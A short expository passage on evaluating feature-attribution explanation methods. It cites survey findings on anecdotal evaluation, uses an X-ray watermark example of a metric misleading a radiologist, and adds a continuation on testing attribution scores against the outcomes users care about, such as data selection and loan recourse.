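A precise metric also doesn't guarantee that the designer has chosen the right task. Rawal and colleagues report that one in three of about 300 papers proposing new explanation methods evaluated them entirely with anecdotes, and only one in seven included a user study. Their own metric, how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output, suits a user who wants to anticipate the model's decisions. But if the watermark appears mostly on X-rays from a hospital with many pneumonia patients, it may predict the output of a model that ignores it. A method that optimised this metric could then rank the watermark highly, and the radiologist might reject a sound model.

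Designing an attribution for a task works best when the user can check the score against the result they care about. A developer selecting training data can train a model on the selection and test it on new cases. Loan applicants can't easily check their scores, so the bank should test its recourse scores against the model's outputs before sending them, and let applicants try a few changes of their own.
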